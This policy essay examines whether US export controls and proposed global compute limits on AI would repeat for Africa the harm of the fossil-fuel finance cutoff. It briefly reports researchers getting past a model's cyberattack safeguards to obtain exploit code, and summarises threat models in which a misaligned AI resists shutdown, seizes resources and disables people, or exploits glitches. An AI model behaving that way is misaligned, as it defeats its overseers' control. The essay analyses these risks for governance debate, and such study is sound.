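The next restriction concerned finished models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Claude Fable 5 was available to customers worldwide and had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

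On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

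The government did not explain the security concern in its letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws.

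Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because the models Anthropic named were already in use. One of them, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese company, so if Anthropic was right, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep this ability from China. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the lack of a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

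The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), put their number at more than 100, many of them large companies. The same day, OpenAI said it was holding back the full release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

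On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often and sent those to an older model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July.

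*Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. The order restricted access to Fable no more in poorer countries than in rich ones. A programmer in Lagos lost access at the same time as one in London and regained it on the same day.

Access to Mythos was much less equal, both before and after the order. Only a short list of countries, companies and other organisations had it before 12 June, and Canada had joined the list that month, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026). American organisations were the first to get it back. On 1 September Anthropic released a successor to Fable for general use, but still gave the new Mythos only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios'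 *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A bank or power company outside that group cannot use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The remaining barrier is largely Anthropic's choice of partners, although the company said it was coordinating with the US government on whom to add.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

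The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, and it applies to the combined total if several data centres work as one. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later rents to such a customer. Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Although China is the target, the rule covers companies from every country under an American arms embargo, including those in Africa. A Congolese or Sudanese company that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in South Africa would trigger the same licence requirement as a Chinese one. Few companies from those countries are likely to need that much compute soon.

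The more immediate effect on Africa could be the loss of Chinese customers. Investors in a data centre want to know that someone will rent the space, and a large Chinese tenant could assure them of that, much as foreign buyers do for investors in African gas fields. If a Kenyan company has to turn away its largest prospective tenant, it may not build at all, and Kenyan users would then lose compute that the rule was not intended to deny them. This is an inference from how the rule works, and no such case is known yet.

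The rule also restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which has long included Egypt, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa are not among them. Buyers headquartered in the United States do not need a licence in the five added countries if the seller reports the transaction. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one.

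All five are fast-growing data-centre markets, and some profited from serving both American and Chinese companies. *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Singapore had begun talks with Washington about "trusted access" for its companies, while Brazil was watching developments. The article relies mostly on an investment adviser, who expected the countries that reached an understanding quickly to attract most of the next projects. It also reported that leaders of both parties in Congress supported tighter controls on chips for China, which could become law before the end of 2026.

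The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. That removed the standing licence requirement for finished models, but the government could still restrict a particular model by sending its developer a letter, as it had with the June order.

### What the American limits were for

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers export controls, presented the November rule as a way to stop companies evading existing controls. In the same statement, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology". Morrison Foerster says the larger aim of the controls since 2022 has been to deny Chinese companies the compute to develop frontier models, for civilian as well as military use.

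The June order came closest to a safety measure, because officials feared that the models could help with cyberattacks. But it was directed at foreigners, and the concern Reuters reported was about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An American criminal could have misused Fable in the same way. The use of export-control law, which applies by destination and nationality, may partly explain the focus on foreigners.

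None of these measures limited how large a model an American company could train. They were meant to keep the United States ahead while its companies went on building. The official case for ending fossil-fuel finance, by contrast, was that fossil fuels harm everyone, including Africans. African governments accused the lenders of breaking their own rule by continuing to burn gas. That accusation doesn't apply to the American limits on AI, which set no limit on Americans' own development of it.

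### Two proposals for worldwide limits

Some researchers want limits that would also bind the United States and China, because they fear that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty to impose such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute, an American non-profit, considers human extinction likely if AI development continues as it is now. The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

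The draft treaty measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Further training of existing models could use at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit for a new model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

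Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. The draft forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored data centre. A university with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that number and have to accept monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues explain that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so without restrictions on research even home computers would eventually become dangerous. They expect that the halt could last decades.

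The treaty's limits would apply to poorer countries because it can only achieve its purpose if they apply to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They suggest offering other governments security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" in return for joining, and using economic sanctions if that fails. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips.

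The executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", a condition most African countries would not meet. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership because it would let the council change the rules quickly. That is a sensible reason in an emergency, but so small a council would leave most governments subject to a treaty they had little power to amend.

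The other proposal, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), leaves more of the terms open. The paper describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop the largest training runs. Chips could be licensed for a fixed number of operations, then stop working until an authority renewed the licence. Companies that rent out compute would have to verify large customers' identities and purposes. Special chips could also encrypt a newly trained model so that nobody could use it elsewhere without a key.

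Al Ramiah and colleagues cite thresholds from other proposals, such as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a group of chips, rather than choosing their own. They want an expert panel to revise the limits regularly. The table compares the 10<sup>20</sup> figure with the chip limits in the other measures, using Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

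| Limit | H100-equivalents | Approximate cost | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 | $500,000 | Chips must be in a monitored data centre |
| November 2026 rule | 758 | $24 million | US licence, if the chips serve companies from embargoed countries or Macau |
| Diffusion Rule, one buyer | 1,700 | $53 million | Order counts towards the national cap |
| Diffusion Rule, one country | 50,000 | $1.6 billion | Special approval or agreement with Washington |
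| Figure cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 100,000 | $3.2 billion | Closer scrutiny |

Of these measures, only the draft treaty would routinely affect a university or a small company in a poor country. They would face inspections but keep their chips. A limit at the bottom of the table would affect only the world's largest data centres.

Al Ramiah and colleagues make some allowance for poorer countries. They would set quotas for chip buyers that reflect "developmental considerations" as well as safety and geopolitics, and they suggest money or technical help for countries with weak regulators. But they don't define those considerations, just as the Glasgow Statement doesn't define its exceptions, so a quota could be large or small. The money would pay for inspecting chips, not for buying them.

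Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain over AI would let poorer countries use safe systems if they accepted limits on dangerous ones. Its value to those countries would depend partly on who set the quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a council convened by the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. No African country belongs to the G7 or the OECD.

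## The case that limits on compute would repeat the injury

African governments have raised few public objections to limits on compute, and none as detailed as Osinbajo's and Museveni's case against ending fossil-fuel finance. They have called AI essential to development and asked for a larger role in writing the rules. Consultants, lawyers and academics have made some of the other arguments, and the rest can only be inferred from the dispute over gas.

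### African reactions to the American limits

After the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nathan-Ross Adams, head of the law consultancy ITLawCo, warned that it could widen the technology gap between Africa and the countries in its top tier. In ITWeb Africa's *A new technology Cold War*, he advised African governments to negotiate together through the African Union and to look for partners in India, Brazil and the Middle East. The US government withdrew the rule before it could have the effect he feared.

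The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 brought a faster response. *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (Mohamet, 2026), a commentary published by the Senegalese news site Senego the morning after the order, called it a signal that Africa could no longer ignore. Toluwani Akinniyi, a cybersecurity consultant, told BusinessDay that many governments thought they had acquired AI when they had only "temporary permission to use infrastructure controlled by another country". He did not blame the United States for protecting its interests, and wanted African governments to protect theirs. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the order showed that a foreign government could cut off access overnight with no appeal. She added that few institutions depended on the two models, because Fable had been public for only a few days.

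None of these commentators speaks for a government. The clearest statement by a minister came in August 2026 from Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister. TechCentral, a South African news site, asked him how neutrality between the United States and China would protect access to advanced chips if that access came to depend on agreements South Africa had not joined. One such agreement is Pax Silica, a non-binding American declaration on AI supply chains. None of its 24 signatories is African. Malatsi replied that neutrality let his government "approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers", and that it would try to preserve access to the best technology. He did not set out a clear plan for doing so, nor did he protest against such agreements.

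His deputy, Mondli Gungubele, told a technology conference in Cape Town in November 2026 that "adoption is not the same as ownership". Tredger (2026) reported the speech in *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* the day after the American rule on rented compute took effect, but Gungubele's complaint was that much of the value of African users' data goes abroad. Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, has sought a partnership with Anthropic, which had to switch off its models in June. He discussed the partnership with the company's chief executive in Silicon Valley, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*.

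The closest thing to a joint African position is the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), which ministers adopted on 16 April, two months before the suspension. They reaffirmed "Africa's sovereign right to harness artificial intelligence" and called for stronger African participation in setting global rules. They also wanted to narrow the gap in electricity, computing power, data and expertise, but did not mention American export controls.

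This restraint probably has several causes. The cutoff affected power stations and gas fields that governments had already planned, often through state companies. The Diffusion Rule never came into force, the June order hit rich countries just as hard, and most African buyers can still import chips without a licence. A government that hopes to attract American data centres also has reason not to quarrel with the United States over a limit that has not yet affected it.

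### Scarcity that no rule caused

Few Africans can get much compute even where no government restricts it. Estimates usually put the continent's share of the world's data-centre capacity below 1%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. Its share of AI chips is probably smaller.

One company's plans give an idea of the scale. *The grid inside the grid* (Awonusi, 2026) recounts that Cassava Technologies, which operates across the continent, announced the launch of an "AI factory" with Nvidia chips in South Africa in March 2026. A year earlier, Cassava had said it planned about 12,000 processors in five African countries. If each did the work of two or three H100s, the plan would amount to roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million by the end of 2025, so Cassava would have about 0.2% of the total.

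Researchers at the University of Oxford found that, at the end of 2024, nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies together offered AI chips in only 32 countries, few of them African. The count left out universities' own machines and local companies such as Cassava, so a few more countries have some capacity. In a 2024 survey by Zindi, an online network for African data scientists, only about 5% of AI practitioners said they had the compute they needed. The respondents judged their own needs, and users of one website may not be typical, but the figure is so low that a better survey would probably still show a severe shortage.

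Price explains much of this. An H100 costs about $31,000, equal to fourteen years of national income per person in Kenya and about seven months in Germany. Renting is more practical. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a typical price in 2025, a research group could rent eight H100s for a week for about $3,400. That is around a year and a half of average income in Kenya and three weeks in Germany.

Electricity is the other obstacle. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reports in *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* that Africa generates only 3% of the world's electricity. South Africa and North Africa account for 65% of that supply but less than 20% of the continent's people, leaving the rest of the continent with about 1% of the world's electricity. The institute estimates that Africa needs $130 billion to $170 billion of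 infrastructure investment a year and currently gets $80 billion. Awonusi worries that companies will arrange private power supplies for their data centres while the public grid stays weak.

If the US government lifted every export control on AI chips, a university in Nairobi would still face the same prices and power cuts. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed each middle-tier country about 50,000 H100s, more than Cassava planned for five countries combined. Current African scarcity is therefore poor evidence of harm from American rules. African power shortages are similarly hard to attribute to the gas finance cutoff, because many utilities could not have paid for or delivered more power anyway.

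A fixed cap on compute that restricts no African company today could still do harm later, if chips become cheaper or an African economy grows and companies there can afford enough computing power to reach the cap. But this objection depends on a forecast, whereas African leaders who objected to the fossil-fuel cutoff could name plants that lenders had declined to finance.

### The six claims, restated for compute

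The table restates the African leaders' six claims about energy as claims about compute. The restatement and the judgments in the last column are inferences. The African Union's ministers have made versions of the claims about need and about having no say, but no African government appears to have made all six.

| Claim about energy | Equivalent claim about compute | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
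| Africans need far more energy | Africans need far more compute | Largely, though the benefits are less certain |
| Gas does jobs that solar cannot yet do cheaply | The best chips and models do jobs that others cannot | More for chips than for models |
| Africa's emissions are small | Africans have few chips and train no frontier models | For ordinary use, but not for dangerous training |
| Others caused the warming | Companies elsewhere built the systems that cause concern | As a claim to help, less as a claim to build the same systems |
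| Lenders still burn and produce gas | The countries that restrict access keep building | Against the American limits, as a complaint of exclusion |
| Africans had no real say | Africans had no real say | Fully |

Osinbajo listed data centres among the things Africans would need power for. But no country has become rich while using very little energy, whereas every country that is now rich became so without modern AI. The case for needing compute rests on what AI may do for farming, medicine or government in future. Those benefits could be very large, but for now an African finance minister has better evidence for building a power line than for building a data centre, which would need the power line too.

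Solar panels and batteries have weakened the case for gas because they give households a substitute that needs no fuel supplier. An open-weight model is a similar substitute, since no foreign government can switch off a copy that a university has downloaded. When Fable 5 went offline, customers could also fall back on Anthropic's older models.

Advanced chips are harder to replace, because they come from a handful of foreign manufacturers and wear out or become obsolete within years. The second-best model is often good enough for translating a form or writing ordinary software, but in cyber defence there may be no good substitute for the best models. A bank in Accra limited to a weaker model than its attackers use could miss a flaw that they find.

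The claim that Africa causes only a small share of the harm changes most when applied to compute. Damage from carbon dioxide grows roughly in proportion to the amount emitted, so a region that adds half a percent to emissions adds about half a percent to the damage. Some AI risks, such as fraud using chatbots, grow in the same way. But the danger that most worries supporters of worldwide limits could come from a single model trained anywhere.

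Cassava's planned fleet, 0.2% of the world's chips, would be enough for a training run that governments have thought worth controlling, whereas the same share of the world's emissions would barely affect the climate. Large training runs usually achieve around 40% of a chip's rated speed. At that rate, 30,000 H100-equivalents working together would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about fourteen weeks. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of a model trained at that scale. Cassava is not about to train one, because its chips would be spread over five countries and busy serving customers.

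American and Chinese companies built the frontier models. If those models prove dangerous, Africans will bear part of a risk they did little to create, as they do with climate change. It would be fair to ask the companies' home countries to pay for inspections, defences and access to safe systems. The climate analogy is a weaker argument for letting latecomers build such models themselves. Past emissions used up most of the carbon the world could release while keeping warming within agreed limits, so latecomers can say that others took their share, but past training runs did not use up a comparable allowance. Letting a country train a dangerous model because others had done so would add to the danger.

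A fairer complaint than hypocrisy is that the American limits exclude people by nationality or by their governments' alliances, as the Diffusion Rule did openly. The charge of hypocrisy does not fit because the limits never required Americans to stop building AI.

Abdillahi offers an older precedent that fits this complaint better than gas does. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and American companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened security products. Freely available software, commercial pressure and collective action by European governments eventually made the controls hard to sustain. The European Union got relief for its members first, and African countries benefited later from a change they had not negotiated. She fears that AI companies will similarly offer the full model at home and a weaker one abroad. Anthropic's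 restriction of Mythos to chosen partners has some of the same effect, though it also excludes most Americans.

A worldwide treaty could be unequal even if every country followed the same rule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American companies could keep selling access to models they had already trained far above the limit, while a new company in Kigali could not train a rival. Osinbajo objected to a similar inequality in climate policy, but here it would come from the American companies' early start rather than the wording of the rule.

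African governments had no vote on the Diffusion Rule, the June order or the November rule. With fossil-fuel finance, they could at least sign or reject the Glasgow Statement, and they are minor shareholders in the World Bank. The April communiqué calls for AI governance that is "inclusive, representative". A treaty council with only American and Chinese members would not meet that description. This objection applies even to a sensible limit, because it concerns who gets to decide.

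### "Enforced technological underdevelopment"

Two American researchers, Gupta and Reddie (2026), make the academic argument most bluntly in *The LLM Mirage*. They contend that US policy wrongly treats the compute used to train a model as a measure of how dangerous it is. In a short passage on the Global South, they say the resulting policy of safety through scarcity amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". They argue that compute thresholds keep local developers out of the market and leave poorer countries dependent on software and data centres that rich countries' companies control. They add that small laboratories, unlike large companies, often cannot afford the paperwork that comes with a threshold.

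The point about paperwork is convincing. Paperwork required by a rule can make compute more expensive even if the rule bans no one from buying it. But Gupta and Reddie do not provide the evidence that the larger charge needs. They do not separate what poorer countries lack because of rules from what those countries lack because chips and power are expensive, and most of the thresholds they discuss are far above anything an African developer has reached.

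Their main argument also counts against the charge. To show that compute controls miss real dangers, they describe systems that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, with models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. If armed forces can get useful results from so little compute, a ministry of agriculture probably can too, for example by recognising crop disease in photographs. Limits on the largest training runs would then leave a good deal of useful AI available.

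Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, reach a more cautious version of the same conclusion. At their two-day workshop in Europe, experts from universities, industry and government worried that the cost of entering the chip industry, together with export controls, would shut smaller economies out of decisions about AI. Naming both causes is reasonable, but the workshop recorded the experts' opinions and did not measure how much harm either cause had done.

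The objection could also be a legal one, that rich countries have a duty to narrow the compute gap. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and the covenant commits its members to international cooperation. A lawyer could argue from this that a government needs a strong reason to deny poor countries a technology so important to development. The United States signed the covenant but never ratified it, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines or memory, have done so.

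The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, imposes a firmer duty, and it does bind the United States. Under Article 66.2, developed countries must give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, a group that includes Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia but not Nigeria, Kenya or South Africa. A government that barred its companies from selling basic AI hardware to Uganda would be acting against the purpose of that article. But the article doesn't require any particular amount of transfer, and the agreement has a security exception. These texts are a reasonable basis for asking for help, but it would be a stretch to read them as giving any country a right to frontier chips, let alone to the most dangerous models.

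### A forecast from the climate talks

Abungu, Malonza and Adan saw the political importance of the comparison before any of these American limits existed, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). They belong to the ILINA Program, an African research group that works on catastrophic risks. They accept that highly capable AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, and they worry that poorer countries' beliefs about development could lead to weaker AI safety rules.

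Abungu and colleagues support the forecast with a case from the 2015 climate summit in Paris. Many developing countries believed that moving away from fossil fuels would slow their growth, and India, the third-largest emitter, took the lead in arguing this. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that climate justice required leaving developing countries room to grow, and that rich countries should make deeper cuts. The final agreement restated the principle of differentiation. Article 4 says that developed countries should take the lead with absolute cuts across their economies, while it only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. They have no doubt that pressure from India and its allies made a big difference.

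They probably overstate how much that belief added. Governments had already written differentiation into the 1992 UN climate convention, as the paper notes. The Paris Agreement weakened it in one respect, by requiring every country to submit a climate plan, whereas the earlier Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets only for richer countries. India and its allies may have done more to preserve the principle than to extend it. They also had bargaining power that African governments lack in AI, because an agreement without India would have left out a major source of emissions.

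The paper's other case involves Africans more directly. TRIPS required countries to protect drug patents for at least twenty years, which kept HIV medicines expensive during the epidemic. South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patents, and in 2001 African governments asked for a special meeting. That November, the trade organisation's members agreed at Doha that the rules should support access to medicines. They confirmed that a government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a drug without the patent holder's consent. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import medicines made under such licences.

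Poorer countries have changed a global technology rule by making a specific demand that was hard to refuse. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because generic HIV drugs cost patent holders money but did not harm patients, whereas an exception for a dangerous AI model could harm people in the country that asked for it.

Abungu and colleagues predict that if governments come to believe highly capable AI systems are essential to development, they might support looser international rules so that AI can advance faster. They might also enforce privacy law weakly to attract foreign developers, or tolerate poor labour conditions for the people who label training data.

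African leaders have adopted much of this belief. At a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called AI "the engine of transformation across sectors", according to the African Union. Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the African Union Commission, described it at a summit in Kigali as a catalyst for growth, APA News reported in *AUC boss champions AI development in Africa*.

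The predicted push for weaker safety rules is less evident. In their April communiqué, the ministers on the African Union Peace and Security Council expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation and AI weapons, and supported "meaningful human control". But they also asked for technology transfer and disclosure of source code to help Africa catch up. That request could conflict with a safety rule that kept the parameters of the most capable models secret, even if the rule was not intended to hold Africans back.

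### Using models and training them

The charge that limits repeat the injury is strongest when a limit takes away a system people already use for ordinary work. A clinic that loses a translation tool suffers at once, though its use of the tool posed little danger to anyone. Akinniyi argued that once governments put AI into healthcare, welfare payments or public finance, access becomes a matter of national security. The June order did limited damage because it ended after nineteen days and customers had barely begun to use Fable 5. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for five years would be much more serious. Hosting the model in Africa might not help, because, as Abdillahi notes, American export law can apply to an American company's technology even on a server abroad.

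The charge is weakest against a ban on training frontier models, since no African laboratory trains them. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024 for several African languages, is closer to the work African developers do. It has about 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.4 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so InkubaLM needed about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The draft treaty would start monitoring training runs at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, more than a thousand times higher. Adapting a much larger open-weight model, with 70 billion parameters, to a billion tokens of Swahili would take about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, also well below that threshold.

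Still, the treaty's limits are low enough that they could affect Africans. With rented H100s at $2.50 an hour, 10<sup>22</sup> operations would cost about $17,000, which a university grant could cover. The ban on new models would begin at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would cost about $1.7 million, an amount a large African bank or telephone company could afford. The Diffusion Rule's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> would cost a hundred times as much, so a limit at that level would stop almost nobody in Africa. The treaty's lower limits could eventually block a company there that wanted to build its own strong general model.

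Africans could also lose from a ban on training that applied only to foreign companies, because they use the models those companies make. If better models would help countries with few doctors diagnose disease, a long halt would harm those countries more than it would harm Germany. This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on how likely the models are to cause a catastrophe. But it differs from the African leaders' complaint of double standards over gas, because a halt that also stopped the leading companies would deny the next generation of models to everyone.

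## The case that AI limits differ or would serve poorer countries

A cap on the largest training runs would first restrict the companies that carry them out, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. By contrast, the cutoff in fossil-fuel finance stopped power plants and gas fields in poorer countries while the lenders' own countries went on burning gas. If that is why the cutoff was unfair, African governments have much less reason to resent a training cap, and may have reason to ask for one.

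### Whom a training cap would stop

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) points out that rich countries and China do most of the development of advanced models. The rest of the argument is an inference from limits others have proposed. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost roughly $170 million. Only a few companies spend that much, and none of them is African.

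Osinbajo complained that rich countries demanded more of Africa than of themselves. That complaint would not apply to a cap on AI computing power that the United States and China accepted, because the cap would hold back some of their own most valuable companies. The nearest equivalent in climate policy is a limit on how much gas Germany or the United States may burn at home, and few African leaders would object to that. This argument does not justify the American export controls, which do not restrict AI training in the United States.

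A cap would also address most of the danger, because a handful of companies do nearly all the training that worries its supporters. By contrast, refusing to finance African gas affects only a tiny share of world emissions.

Latecomers might gain some ground. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, an ability that costs $170 million to train today would cost about $6 million in three years, which a large African company might afford. The leading companies would also have the better methods, but they could no longer pull ahead by buying more chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would remove this advantage for latecomers, because it restricts research into better methods and sets a much lower ceiling.

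### Six ways highly capable AI could hurt poorer countries

In 2023 Abungu, Malonza and Adan predicted that poorer countries' hopes for AI might lead them to support weaker safety rules. The 2024 paper, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gives those countries reasons to want strong rules. Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can probably pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They cite experts who expected such systems within five to ten years, or roughly 2029 to 2034.

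The first harm is economic. Poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI can do call-centre work, a European company that moved that work abroad can bring it home and automate it. Robots could later do the same to factory work, which would close off the usual route out of poverty: employing many low-paid workers to make goods for export. Most of the profits would go to the countries that own the models.

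AI could also make wars more frequent and more destructive. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers risks less political backlash for fighting, and a small group with autonomous drones could mount a large attack. Armed groups that cannot build such weapons might get them from smugglers or foreign backers, who already supply drones to factions in Sudan, according to reports the paper cites.

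AI would also help dictators. They depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or turn on them. An AI system used to watch dissidents, censor the news or fire on a crowd is less likely to disobey out of conscience. Many poorer countries lack the honest courts, privacy regulators and well-funded civic groups that might resist such uses.

The fourth and fifth harms concern what people believe. A system that knows a user's personal details and talks like a friend could be very persuasive. Abungu and colleagues think people in poorer countries would be more vulnerable to this because they tend to trust technology more and have had less schooling. They also expect Western values to spread through AI, since models learn mostly from Western text and the people who rate their answers during training add their own norms. They doubt that retraining a model on local data would do much to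 change this.

The last harm is mass death. Developers do not know how to make sure a model adopts the goals they intend. A highly capable system with the wrong goals might resist being switched off, gather money and computing power, and disable the people who could interfere. In the worst case it would kill everyone.

The table gives the main evidence in the paper from AI that already existed in 2024. The judgments in the last column are inferences.

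| Harm | Evidence from existing AI | Would a cap on the largest training runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and exports | Little; mainly economists' predictions | Somewhat, by slowing automation |
| Worse wars | AI that helps Israel's military choose targets; AI in some African drones | Little, because weapons can run on small models |
| Lasting dictatorship | Surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe | Little, because existing tools are good enough |
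| Manipulation | Models that seem to learn persuasion from internet text | Somewhat |
| Loss of culture | More secular answers from GPT-3's successor after human raters helped to train it | Hardly at all |
| Mass death | Systems that win games by exploiting glitches | Yes, if larger models are the dangerous ones |

Mass death is therefore the main reason for a poorer country to want a training cap, but it is also the harm for which the existing evidence is most indirect. Abungu and colleagues do not recommend a cap. They want governments to appoint expert study groups on highly capable AI, include its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press Western governments and the leading companies. They doubt that a country could protect itself alone, because its citizens could use a virtual private network to reach a blocked model.

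All six arguments rest on forecasts of how capable models will become and how such models would affect poor countries. The forecast about capability has held up well so far. The paper's example of an agent acting in the world ordered a pizza by telephone. Eighteen months later, the US government suspended Fable 5 because it feared the model could help with cyberattacks. The forecast about poor countries has weaker support. For example, the claim that people with less schooling are easier to manipulate draws on studies of who believes misinformation, but believing misinformation is not the same as being persuaded by a chatbot.

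Abungu and colleagues also argue that mass deaths in poorer countries would be particularly unjust if the cause was a technology that rich countries built and mainly profited from. African leaders use a similar fairness argument about climate change to ask for an exemption, but with AI the argument supports asking the companies that create the danger to stop.

### Expert and public opinion

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a July 2026 Geneva Graduate Institute study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed 17 people who work on AI governance, including diplomats, technical experts and academics. Fourteen of them (82%) rated their worry about catastrophic risks from AI at six or more out of ten. Of seven risks, the group ranked military use as the most severe and loss of control as the least severe, though 59% still rated the likely impact of loss of control as high or very high.

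The sample is tiny, and people who work on AI governance may worry more than most. It is also very weak evidence about Africa, because Ebner and colleagues struggled to recruit African experts, some of whom cancelled at the last minute, and used Latin America as their main case. In interviews, experts expected catastrophe to come from AI combined with weak governments, military rivalry or control by a few companies, and rarely described AI as dangerous in itself. Their concerns are closer to the first five harms than to the sixth.

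Surveys of the public are much larger. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports findings from 25 countries that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed in the first half of 2025. Interviewers questioned people face to face in the three sub-Saharan countries surveyed.

| Share of adults | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | United States |
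|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard nothing about AI | 49% | 32% | 34% | 5% |
| More concerned than excited | 31% | 24% | 30% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned | 17% | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 54% | 46% | 64% | 44% |
| Trust the United States to | 62% | 79% | 50% | 44% |
| Trust China to | 61% | 79% | 57% | 13% |
| Trust the European Union to | 58% | 72% | 42% | 43% |

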